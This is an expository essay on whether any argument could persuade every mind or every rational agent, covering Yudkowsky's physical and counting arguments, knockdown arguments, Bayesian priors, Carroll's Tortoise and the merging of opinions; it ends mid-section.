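# Is there an argument that would persuade every rational agent to act against its own interests?

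## What would a universally compelling argument be?

A universally compelling argument is one that would persuade every mind in a stated class to accept its conclusion. The class might be all possible minds, all rational ones, or only human ones, and such an argument might exist for one class but not another. The phrase is best known from *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He held that for any argument, some possible mind would hear it and not be persuaded.

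Yudkowsky argued that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them, and that possible minds vary enormously. He was responding to people who expected any sufficiently advanced mind to discover the one true morality and obey it, so that nobody would need to program it in. Others held a milder version, in which an AI free of human constraints would arrive at virtue "of its own accord", perhaps a virtue its makers had never thought of. If either view were right, much of the work of giving a machine good values would be unnecessary, because sufficient intelligence would produce them.

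An argument that could turn any machine toward morality would have to persuade even a machine that wanted something quite different to act against its own interests. This can also be a worry, because if one argument could do that to every rational agent, other arguments might be used to do it for worse ends.

### Terms

In logic, an *argument* is a conclusion together with the premises someone offers to support it. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false, and sound if its premises are also true. A mugger who demands your money or your life offers no premises, but changes your situation so that handing over your wallet becomes sensible. An argument can change only what the hearer believes or wants.

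Here, a *mind* is any physical system that takes in information and forms beliefs or decisions, however strangely it works. People are minds, and so is a machine built to disbelieve everything it is told.

*Rational agent* has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a rational agent has coherent beliefs and choices, so it does not believe contradictions or prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. In the thick sense, it must also respond correctly to whatever reasons there are. A man who lets his children go hungry to enlarge his bottle cap collection, and does so efficiently, can be rational in the thin sense. Whether he is rational in the thick sense depends on whether the children's hunger gives him a reason to act regardless of what he wants, and philosophers have never agreed about that.

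An agent's *interests* are what it values on reflection, which may differ from its welfare. A mother who gives her son a kidney may end up in worse health, but she acts in her interests if she cares most about his life. To make her act against them, someone would have to persuade her to keep the kidney.

The word *compel* needs the most care, because it has both a causal and a normative sense. Suppose a student works through Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. She grants every premise and agrees that every step is valid, but says she has no view on whether there is a largest prime. The proof has not compelled her in the causal sense, because she did not end up believing its conclusion, but it has compelled her in the normative sense, because she is irrational not to believe it.

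Yudkowsky's claim concerns the causal sense, which is about what minds do when presented with an argument. Moral philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant usually mean the normative sense. They hold that the moral law binds every rational being, including those who ignore it. A reader could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky claims about possible minds and still agree with the Kantians.

### Four claims

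Even in the causal sense, people run several claims together. Fix some conclusion, say that the hearer should give away half her income, and compare these:

| Claim | What comes first | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One argument moves all minds | The argument | For each argument, one possible mind that stays unmoved |
| One argument moves all rational agents | The argument | For each argument, one possible rational agent that stays unmoved |
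| One argument moves all humans | The argument | For each argument, one human who stays unmoved |
| For each person, some argument moves that person | The person | One person whom no argument moves |

An argument that persuaded all minds would persuade all rational agents and all humans, so each person would have an argument that works on them. None of these implications holds in reverse. An argument might persuade every rational agent but fail on many muddled humans. It might also persuade every human through some quirk of the human brain but fail on a perfectly coherent machine. Yudkowsky allowed that some arguments might compel "any neurologically intact human", but thought this a very different matter philosophically.

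The claim about each person is weaker still. Suppose that only scripture persuades Ann, that only statistics persuade Ben, and that each stops listening as soon as the other kind of evidence comes up. A speaker who knows them both can persuade each separately, but no single speech will persuade both. Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim about all minds, but refuting it would not refute any of the weaker claims about rational agents, about humans or about each person.

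Whether some argument could persuade every rational agent to act against its own interests depends largely on what "rational" includes. On a thick definition, a rational agent is one that responds correctly to reasons. If an argument gives such an agent a decisive reason to accept the conclusion, and the agent understands the argument, it will accept the conclusion, so an argument persuades such agents exactly when it should. The risk is that this definition makes an argument universally compelling too easily, because a speaker can always say that anyone who rejected it was not rational.

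### Earlier versions of the idea

The Belgian scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca described that maneuver in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They wrote that argumentation aims to win the assent of particular hearers and is therefore relative to them. They called argumentation *persuasive* if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and *convincing* if it aims at "the adherence of every rational being". The hearers of convincing argumentation are the *universal audience*. Philosophers know that few people will ever read them, but they claim to address this audience, meaning that anyone who understood their reasons would have to agree. The universal audience's agreement is normative because it is "a matter, not of fact, but of right".

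Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca recognized, however, that each speaker has to imagine the universal audience and builds it out of what he knows of his fellow humans, so every culture has had its own. When an argument meant for everybody fails to convince somebody, the speaker can disqualify that person as stupid or abnormal, but this becomes ridiculous once the people disqualified are numerous or plainly clever. The conference paper *Perelman’s Universal Audience* (2002) argues that the notion is used in two senses, a factual universality that nobody can reach and a universality of right that includes only a well-read few. Fewer people can follow a difficult argument, so fewer could give the assent that its author counts as universal.

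In 1981, the American philosopher Robert Nozick joked about the ambition to find a universally compelling argument. In a passage that Schmidtz (2002) quotes at length in *Robert Nozick*, he called philosophy a coercive activity, an attempt to get someone to believe something whether he wants to or not. But the penalty for refusing is weak. A hearer who doesn't mind being called "irrational" can happily keep his old belief, and even if he has no possible reply, he might just sit there, silent and smiling. Nozick suggested that perhaps philosophers need arguments strong enough to physically shake the hearer's brain, so that "if the person refuses to accept the conclusion, he dies."

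Nozick was mocking the ambition to compel assent, and wanted a philosophy that sets its thoughts beside the reader's own without seeking agreement. But his joke also shows that someone who ought to accept a valid argument may still not accept it. Even an argument that killed anyone who rejected it would not persuade everyone, since only the survivors would agree. It would produce unanimity by eliminating dissenters, much as the speaker in *The New Rhetoric* does by no longer counting them as rational.

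In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), the American metaphysician Peter van Inwagen dropped the demands that a successful philosophical argument convince every sane and rational person and that it convert a determined opponent. He had once supposed that Church's Thesis, a claim about which functions a mechanical procedure can compute, had a proof good enough for any rational person. Then he learned that László Kalmár, an important authority, doubted the thesis. He was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational, so he changed his mind about the proof. Van Inwagen instead tests an argument by imagining a debate before an audience of ideal agnostics, who are intelligent, objective people with unlimited time and no leaning either way. The argument succeeds if its proponent can use it to bring them to belief while an equally ideal opponent raises objections.

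Van Inwagen thinks every argument for a substantive philosophical thesis fails that test too. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, found this puzzling, since he had rejected the stricter tests because no philosophical argument passes them. They suggested counting an argument as a success if it increases the agnostics' inclination to accept the conclusion. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, argued that the trouble arises because van Inwagen never settled how much evidence his audience requires. He compared that audience to a criminal jury, which can convict only if guilt is proved beyond a reasonable doubt. But a jury has a special reason for such a high standard, because it is deciding whether to hold someone criminally liable, while the agnostics are only deciding what to believe. Both revisions allow an argument to succeed by shifting a belief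 without reversing it.

The nearest thing in this literature to a universally compelling argument is the *knockdown argument*. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) defines this as an argument that anyone would be strongly irrational to reject if they understood it and had no reason to doubt their grasp of it. He does not define it as one whose premises lead all experts to accept its conclusion, because experts can share a bias and agree on a bad argument, or may never have heard of a good one. The definition leaves out people with reason to doubt their grasp of the argument because they can rationally hold back. Claire, for example, understands the argument but believes, wrongly but on excellent grounds, that she has just swallowed peyote. Rejection must be *strongly* irrational because rejecting even a feeble argument for no reason is a little irrational.

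On this definition, a knockdown argument can fail to convince anyone. If the hearers are biased or perverse, "complaints should be lodged with the audience, not the argument". A knockdown argument can also have a false conclusion. Ballantyne thinks nineteenth-century physicists plausibly had knockdown arguments for the luminiferous ether, the medium they took to carry light. Physics discarded the ether after Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. So even an agent that accepted every knockdown argument would sometimes believe falsehoods.

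Van Inwagen holds that geology and history have knockdown arguments and that philosophy has none. Ballantyne doubts that anyone can comfortably hold both views. Historians have established that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925. It follows that the world did not begin five minutes ago, which is a philosophical thesis. Astronomers have established that the earth rotates, so motion exists and Zeno was wrong. If the facts are established and the entailments are obvious, the philosophical conclusions look established too.

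Keller (2015), in *On Knockdown Arguments*, replied that an argument may be knockdown in one setting and beg the question in another. Peterson's birth certificate, for example, is excellent evidence against somebody who dates the birth to 1926, but it is useless against somebody who suspects that the whole world, certificates included, appeared five minutes ago, because relying on it assumes the point in dispute. *The Knockdown Argument Paradox* examines an extreme kind of argument, whose premise is identical to its conclusion: Taylor Swift is or is not human, therefore Taylor Swift is or is not human. This argument is obviously sound, but it is hard to see how it gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

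Ballantyne could answer that a person who seriously doubts the past is strongly irrational, so the argument from the certificate is knockdown after all. Perhaps she is, but then she was irrational before she saw the certificate, so the certificate is not the cause. Keller's position seems stronger here. In later work, which Stephen Downes summarizes, Keller argued more generally that an argument can establish its conclusion for one person and not for another, and that it does so for those who know it to be sound and free of fallacy. If that is right, an argument's force depends on the hearer even in the normative sense.

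### Priors and expected utility

Probability theory has an exact way to describe what a hearer brings to an argument. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent should assign to a hypothesis H once it has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior*, the probability the agent assigned to H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence was overall. Suppose an argument draws attention to evidence that is ten times as likely if H is true as if H is false, and two agents follow the rule exactly. One of van Inwagen's neutral agnostics, starting at 50 percent, ends at about 91 percent, while a hearer who starts at one in a thousand ends at about 1 percent.

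In Yudkowsky's example, somebody has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. An observer who began by treating every mix of red and white as equally likely puts the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7. Another mind that also follows Bayes' rule could put it at 2/7. The prior behind that answer, which Yudkowsky calls perhaps less "reasonable", need not be strange. Somebody who was sure from the start that the barrel held six red balls and six white, and that nobody puts the drawn balls back, would conclude that two red and five white remain.

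What an agent chooses depends on its values as well as its beliefs. Decision theorists represent what an agent values by *utilities*, numbers that are higher for the outcomes it prefers. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coherent agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose a stranger asks the hearer to give up something worth 10 units of utility and promises a return worth 100. Let H be the hypothesis that he will keep his promise. The hearer who assigns H a probability of 91 percent expects a return of 91 and agrees, while the hearer who assigns it 1 percent expects a return of 1 and refuses. The argument got the agnostic to agree by raising the probability the agnostic assigned to H, without changing the agnostic's utilities.

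On the standard account, a thinly rational agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by expected utility. Neither rule fixes the prior or the utilities, so two such agents can hear the same argument and respond differently. A thick account might add a correct prior that every rational being ought to share. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this proposal in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). One candidate is the *universal prior*, which gives each possible universe a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of a computer program that describes it, so simpler universes start out more likely. Aaronson thinks the assumption that a single prior governs, or should govern, everybody's judgments involves a good deal of debatable metaphysics.

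Philosophers have a closely related dispute over *uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude toward a claim. Ballantyne points out that if uniqueness fails so badly that the same evidence always allows one person to rationally believe a claim and another to rationally deny it, then there are no knockdown arguments in any field, including geology and philosophy. The philosopher Roger White objects that if the evidence permits either attitude, choosing one looks no better than tossing a coin. A Bayesian can partly answer him by saying that a thinly rational agent's choice isn't random, because its prior determines how it responds to the evidence. But White can then ask what makes one prior better than another.

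## Does the range of possible minds rule one out?

Two coherent agents with different priors can respond differently to the same argument, but this doesn't show that every argument fails to persuade some agent. In June 2008, Yudkowsky gave two arguments for that stronger claim. His argument from the number of possible minds fails as a proof. His physical argument, which describes how to build a mind that disagrees, succeeds, but it proves less than some readers have supposed.

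### The counting argument

Yudkowsky first made the counting argument in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), where he warned against generalizing about what AIs will do. All humans share one brain architecture, he wrote, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. To make the range of minds countable, he considered only those that somebody could specify in a trillion bits or less. That is about 125 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The argument then runs as follows:

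1. There are about 2 to the trillionth power ways to fill a trillion bits, a number some 300 billion digits long, and each might specify a mind.
2. A single exception makes a claim about all minds false, so such a claim has 2 to the trillionth chances to be false.
3. "This argument persuades every mind" is a claim about all minds.
4. So, however convincing an argument seems, at least one possible mind doesn't accept it.

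A large number of possible minds does not by itself make it likely that one of them would reject the argument. Suppose that each mind has a probability p of rejecting it, independently of the others. The probability that all n minds accept it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a billion and there are 100 billion minds, this is less than one in 10⁴³. But if p is zero, the probability is 1 no matter how many minds there are, and someone who believes in a universally compelling argument thinks that p is zero. The formula also doesn't apply if a single fact about reasoning determines how every mind responds, because the responses are then not independent, and adding more minds does not make a rejection more likely.

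Some claims are true of everything in a huge set. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the claim that all the numbers from one to a trillion are positive. A less trivial example is that if minds are computer programs, none of them can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This follows from work Alan Turing published in 1936, which didn't require checking the programs one by one. Another commenter questioned whether a large number of designs implies a large number of minds. Leading researchers once expected to find minds among systems built from symbolic logic, and that enormous space may not contain any.

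In 2013, users of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, argued over whether the counting argument was valid. The user who started the discussion suspected it refuted itself, because "claims about all minds are very unlikely to be true" sounds like a claim about all minds. Others answered that it is a claim about claims. The user accepted this but raised a better objection. A prime number picked at random is almost certainly odd, but that is no reason to doubt that 2 is an even prime, because 2 wasn't picked at random. Similarly, a philosopher who proposes a universally compelling moral argument chooses it because she thinks something in the nature of minds guarantees that it works, not at random.

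One defender of the counting argument replied that the exact probability that a given mind accepts the philosopher's argument doesn't matter. Unless it is 0 or 1, the chance that every mind accepts the argument shrinks as the number of minds grows. But the philosopher believes the probability for each mind is exactly 1. Another defender conceded that counting cannot refute her, and held only that nobody should believe in a universally compelling argument without a good reason. That seems right. The counting argument puts the burden of proof on her, though she may be able to meet it.

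Yudkowsky wrote that some possible mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine", so his reasoning rules out a universally persuasive argument only if a mind could consistently hear that argument and reject it. A later version, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, is more cautious. It supposes at least a billion yes-or-no design choices and concludes only that a claim about all possible AIs is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one. Someone still has to describe an exception to show that a claim about all possible AIs is false.

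### The physical argument

Yudkowsky's other argument does describe one:

1. A mind is a physical system, and everything it thinks or decides is an event in that system.
2. So when a mind accepts an argument, something physical happens. Perhaps a transistor puts out +3 volts.
3. For any physical system that does one thing after hearing an argument, somebody could in principle build another that does something else.
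4. So for any mind that accepts an argument, there could be a very similar mind that rejects it.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* describes a machine mind with a trapdoor under one of its transistors. When the transistor is about to signal assent to an argument, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates dissent. This breaks no law of physics, because the builders put him there. For an argument to persuade every mind, something would have to stop him, even though the builders put nothing in the machine that could.

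A commenter asked how the two figures differed, and what would happen if something made the blue woman appear every time. Builders could install her in a particular machine, which would then accept the argument, but if they left her out, nothing would stop the grey man from making the machine reject it.

This reasoning doesn't depend on probabilities, because it requires only one possible mind that rejects each argument. The same mind could even serve for every argument, if it were designed to reject whatever anyone said to it.

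### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought that people expect the blue woman because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a phrase the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used to mock the idea that the mind is separate from the body. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people picture programming an AI as giving instructions to a little ghost inside it, which looks them over and decides whether it likes them. He quoted stories from people who had tutored beginning programmers, including one about a student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, so the answer was always zero. The student thought the computer should have put the steps in the right order, since the right order was obvious. A human assistant might have done so, but the computer ran the steps as written.

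If an AI contained a ghost, a reasonable self separate from its code, the ghost could hear the one true morality, recognize that the code was mistaken, and override it. Without a ghost, only more code can override the code. Programmers could build an AI that reviews its own source code and returns it with objections, but the standards behind those objections would also come from its design. An AI can still produce things its makers couldn't have thought of. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, found better moves than its programmers could by running the program they had written. Yudkowsky thought a mind without any built-in assumptions would be a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

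The diagnosis explains why some people find universally compelling arguments natural, but someone can expect a moral AI without believing in ghosts. In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, one reader suggested that an AI cleverer than us might discover our moral mistakes. Yudkowsky asked where its judgment of what was correct would come from, if not from a ghost. Another reader answered that the human brain uses the same process to judge that murder is wrong and that six times seven is 42, so an AI that could understand anything would also understand ethics. This claim about how reasoning works may be false, but the fact that machines are physical doesn't refute it. The reader also admitted that a mind need not work this way, and was only predicting that the first programmers would imitate human minds.

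### Has the altered machine really rejected the argument?

A grey man who acts at the last moment may change what the machine reports without changing what it believes. A man with a gun to his head can deny that the earth is round while still believing that it is. If the machine likewise still believes the conclusion it denies, the argument did persuade it.

Suppose an engineer argues from her measurements that a bridge is unsafe, and a machine that manages a fleet of trucks hears the argument. If a grey man at the printer reverses the machine's conclusion, it prints "the bridge is safe" but sends its trucks the long way around, so it plainly believes the engineer. If the grey man instead reverses the conclusion in the machine's memory, it sends the trucks across and budgets for no accidents, so by any ordinary test it believes that the bridge is safe. Perhaps the argument persuaded it for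 an instant before the grey man acted. But the builders can make the change even earlier, by giving the machine a low opinion of engineers. It then doubts the measurements and never concludes that the bridge is unsafe, so the argument doesn't persuade it even for an instant.

Some readers doubted that an altered system would be a single mind. One imagined a computer copy of himself, attached to a device that resets it whenever somebody asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the copy a mind but wouldn't count the device as part of it. This is a fair objection to the grey man at the printer, and perhaps to the one in the memory. It doesn't apply to the machine that distrusts engineers, because its distrust isn't a separate device but part of how it weighs evidence, as a person's would be. In any case, a mind can have a very local fault. After a stroke, some people sincerely deny that their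 arm is paralyzed, even when a doctor asks them to lift it and they can't.

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky counted almost anything a computer could calculate as a "mind", when a mind ought at least to be able to pursue goals in the real world. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), by Chris Hallquist, stressed that the claim covers proofs and scientific evidence as well as morality. Its examples included minds that reject basic rules of logic and minds that never learn from experience. A commenter called dspeyer made a similar objection, describing a mind that doesn't want to die, knows that a certain poison would kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison, which soon ends its existence as a mind. dspeyer argued that if we consider only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, some arguments are universally compelling, at least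 in mathematics.

Others replied that a mind can function well while refusing particular arguments, and may even benefit from refusing them. They cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely understand a point if understanding it would mean losing their jobs. A mind that ignored logic on a single subject might do very well, though one that ignored it everywhere would probably not last long. So the example of the poison drinker isn't enough to show that any particular argument works on every mind that functions.

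Yudkowsky expected someone to say that a system that reasons differently is "by definition" not a mind. One of Hallquist's commenters called this a dodge, and it is one if a system has to accept the disputed argument to count as a mind. Another commenter proposed testing whether a mind tends to form true beliefs from many kinds of evidence. That test is fairer because we can apply it without first deciding which arguments a mind ought to accept. But it picks out a smaller class of competent minds, and the claim about all minds is still false.

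### Did anyone believe otherwise?

The most common objection to Yudkowsky's claim is that it is trivial, because nobody ever thought an argument could persuade a rock or a machine that prints "2+2=5" forever. One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought anyone had believed in an argument that would convince every mind, since we meet irrational minds every day. This reader wrote that the view worth attacking is that some arguments would compel "any sufficiently rational mind". Kant, for example, never claimed that everyone who heard his argument for the moral law would accept it.

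Some philosophers claim much less than Kant did. Ballantyne notes that the American philosopher David Lewis agreed with van Inwagen that philosophy has no knockdown arguments. Both held this view without relying on the example of the little grey man. But Ballantyne adds that philosophers often write as though they had proved their conclusions, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the same of people in general.

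So the objection is right about what philosophers officially believe, but Yudkowsky was mainly arguing with people who had expectations about AI, and some of them did expect any sufficiently advanced machine to arrive at morality. He cited the science fiction writer John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a novel to a universal morality that must persuade any AI. He also said that in 1996 he was among those who hoped an AI left free would find virtue without help.

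Some people still hold this hope. One speaker in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept that an AI could discover, recalled believing from 1999 to 2012 that an AI superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. The speaker later gave up this belief because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, seemed strong evidence that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. But by about 2025, the speaker had come to think that the leading language models had grasped what it means to be good, and that this fitted the old belief far better than the new one.

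If "any AI" means any AI that somebody could build, this hope fails because of the physical argument. Some of those AIs would reject even the best possible case for morality, so whether an AI is good depends on how its makers build it. The good behavior of particular language models doesn't show otherwise. Their makers trained them on human writing and then to behave well, so they are poor evidence about minds that weren't trained that way.

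However, the physical argument doesn't show that an AI that rejects morality is likely. Engineers don't choose designs at random, and they try to build machines that do what people want. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI has to survive on its own and compete with others for resources, and that these demands might leave highly intelligent AIs less varied than humans. This is a guess about which minds will exist, and we can't settle it by knowing which minds are possible.

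The argument also doesn't show that morality is a matter of opinion. Hallquist had heard of someone citing it as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He answered that there could be a mind that would go on believing the earth is a few thousand years old whatever evidence it saw. Such a mind wouldn't make the earth's age a matter of opinion, and a mind that no moral argument could persuade wouldn't make morality one either.

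### Is the altered machine rational?

Someone who believes in such an argument can claim only that it would persuade every rational mind. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* thought that any "rational and sufficiently intelligent AI" with no other goals would accept his moral principle. A machine with a grey man inside is a counterexample to this only if it is rational, and Yudkowsky's method of constructing it doesn't guarantee that.

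The truck machine with the altered memory accepts the engineer's measurements and accepts that they mean the bridge is unsafe, but it also believes the bridge is safe. Its beliefs contradict each other, so it is not rational even in the thin sense. The machine that distrusts engineers might be coherent, if its distrust fits with its other beliefs. It could still fail to be rational in the thick sense, if the measurements give it a good reason to believe the engineer and it doesn't respond to that reason.

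The engineer was arguing from evidence, which a coherent agent can doubt if it has a different prior. It is less clear how a coherent agent could doubt a proof whose premises it accepts. The physical argument guarantees that some machine will reject the proof, but not that the machine will be coherent when it does. It therefore shows that no argument causally compels all minds, but leaves open whether one compels all rational agents.

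## Must every rational agent accept a proof, or enough evidence?

A proof is the argument most likely to persuade every rational agent, because a hearer who accepts its premises seems to have nothing left to dispute. But in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined a hearer who accepts the premises and still refuses the conclusion.

### Carroll's regress

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises from the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, along with the conclusion that Euclid reaches:

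- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. The conversation then goes like this:

1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees as soon as he has written C in his notebook.
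2. Achilles announces that Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if", and that someone who failed to see its truth could accept A, B and C without accepting Z. So Achilles adds (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
3. The Tortoise grants D and still holds out. Achilles says that Logic will now take it "by the throat". The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, which gives (E): if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

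When the narrator passes by some months later, the list has 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. According to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

Achilles goes wrong by offering a rule of inference as if it were a premise. The rule is *modus ponens*, by which a thinker infers "Y" from "X" and "if X then Y". A premise is a sentence that the hearer accepts, while a rule is something the hearer does with sentences. Once Achilles writes C in the notebook, it is one more sentence, and the Tortoise still needs the rule to infer anything from it. C is therefore unnecessary for a hearer who already reasons by the rule and useless to one who doesn't. The student who accepted every step of Euclid's proof about prime numbers, yet had no view on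 its conclusion, is in the same position as the Tortoise, and more lines in the proof wouldn't help her.

The British philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, concluded that learning to infer means "learning to do something". Yudkowsky applied the same lesson to machines in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He wrote that a mind needs a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to its beliefs once it believes X and "if X then Y". Without one, it can collect premises forever and never conclude Y. This is why he thought that a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock, with no process left for an argument to start. A reader, Ari, objected that the Tortoise could now demand a second dynamic telling the mind to run the first, and so on without end. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things". A computer can add two numbers without a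 further instruction to obey its instructions, and proof-checking software has its rules of inference in its code for the same reason.

Yudkowsky extended the point from belief to action. Suppose a mind concludes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", a word he made up. It will do nothing unless some process in it turns that conclusion into movement. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things doesn't help, for the same reason that adding C didn't help Achilles. If "fuzzle" means "morally right", as one reader proposed, then even a perfect proof that an act is right moves only a mind that already tends to do what it believes is right.

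### What coherence requires

The Tortoise shows that a mind can refuse a proof, but it isn't rational, even in the thin sense. An agent with coherent probabilities can't be more doubtful of a valid argument's conclusion than it is of all the premises put together:

1 − P(Z) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B))

An agent that is certain of A and B must therefore be certain of Z, and one that assigns each premise a probability of 95 percent must assign Z at least 90 percent.

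An agent meets this standard only if it sees every consequence of what it believes, and no person or computer does. One of Yudkowsky's readers said they knew that *aqua* is Latin for water but hadn't noticed it in *aqueduct*. Real reasoners can miss a proof's conclusion because they are slow or never bring the premises together.

Even an ideally coherent agent can reject the conclusion of most proofs by giving up a premise. Zeno argued from plausible premises that nothing moves. An agent that is 99 percent sure that things move can coherently stay that sure, but only if the probabilities it assigns to each premise being false add up to at least 99 percent. Most of us react to Zeno in roughly this way, even if we can't say which premise is false.

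When an argument has no premises, an agent can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting one. "If A and B are true, then Z is true" is a truth of logic, and every coherent agent gives it a probability of 1. So some arguments are universally compelling for ideally coherent agents, in both the causal and normative senses. Mathematicians can put any theorem into this form by stating the axioms first. For example, they can say that if certain axioms hold, there is no largest prime. But a statement that is true however the world turns out doesn't give anyone a reason to hand over a wallet. An argument for doing that needs a premise about the world or about what matters, and a coherent agent can doubt such a premise.

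### The barrel

Premises about the world rest on evidence, which leaves coherent agents much more freedom. Suppose Laura and Simon each think red and white equally likely before any balls are drawn from Yudkowsky's barrel. They then both watch somebody draw four red balls and one white.

Laura began by treating every share of red balls, from none to all, as equally probable, and she assumes that the share stays the same from draw to draw. To forecast the next ball, she averages over the possible shares p, giving more weight to those that make the draws she saw more likely. Zabell (1989) gives the calculation for r red balls in m draws, where both integrals run from 0 to 1:

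P(next ball is red) = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp = (r + 1) / (m + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*. With four red balls in five draws it gives 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Simon is sure that the barrel held six balls of each color and that nobody puts the drawn ones back, so all he can learn from the draws is which balls are gone. He answers 2/7, or about 29 percent.

The same five balls raised Laura's forecast and lowered Simon's, and neither broke Bayes' rule. If Simon is right about the barrel, his forecast is the better one. But the same pattern of reasoning can be absurd elsewhere. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky described someone who is certain that the sun rises only when a slip marked "Yes" comes out of a barrel with a limited number of them. Each sunrise uses up a slip, so this person grows less confident of the next one. Yudkowsky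 also imagined minds that always expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If you asked them why they keep using a method that never works, they would give its past failures as the reason.

A rational agent can't avoid all this just by starting with a neutral prior, as Laura apparently does, because treating all possibilities alike gives different priors depending on what counts as a possibility. Laura treats every *share* of red balls as equally likely. Somebody else could treat every *sequence* of colors as equally likely, so that five reds in a row is as probable as any other run of five. This person gives red a 50 percent chance on the next draw whatever has come before, and never learns anything. In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which a monkey fills an urn with balls that each have a one-in-four chance of being red. After three reds, the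 chance that the fourth ball is red is still one in four. He concluded that an agent with a "maximum-entropy prior" never learns. In the comments on badger's *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias* (2011), a reader objected that the uniform prior does change with evidence. That is true of Laura's prior, which is uniform over shares, but not of one that is uniform over sequences.

### When evidence brings agents together

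Some disagreements of this kind fade as the evidence grows. Suppose each drawn ball goes back into the barrel, and Beth starts out expecting very few reds. Her prior over the share of red is a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(1, 11.5), and Laura's is Beta(1, 1). An agent with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior makes forecasts as if it had already seen *a* red balls and *b* white ones. After *r* red balls in *m* draws, its probability that the next ball is red is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *m*). QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses this rule as its main example.

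| Draws so far | Laura's forecast of red | Beth's forecast of red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.080 |
| 4 red in 5 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 80 red in 100 | 0.794 | 0.720 |
| 800 red in 1,000 | 0.799 | 0.791 |

After five draws, Beth's forecast is 2/7, the same as Simon's. But hers has risen from 8 percent and is moving toward Laura's, while his has fallen from 50 percent. If a seventh red ball appeared, Simon would have seen an event he had given zero probability, and Bayes' rule would require him to divide by zero.

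In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it as showing that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data. More exactly, let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for an endless series of observations that both will see. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the series. If P and Q give zero probability to exactly the same events, then each agent is certain that dₙ will shrink toward zero. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, explain this condition as requiring the agents to agree on which events are possible.

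The proof uses the probability that one agent gave to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that the other gave. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the probabilities the two agents gave it just before seeing it. Under the condition, the ratio settles at some finite number above zero. It couldn't settle if the agents' forecasts kept differing by much, so the forecasts must converge.

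Agreement can take a long time. QuantEcon simulated two agents who initially gave heads an 11 percent and an 89 percent chance. Both then watched 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. Their forecasts for the next flip ended up about one percentage point apart. But dₙ had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so their probabilities still differed by 23 points on some claim about the coin's long-run future.

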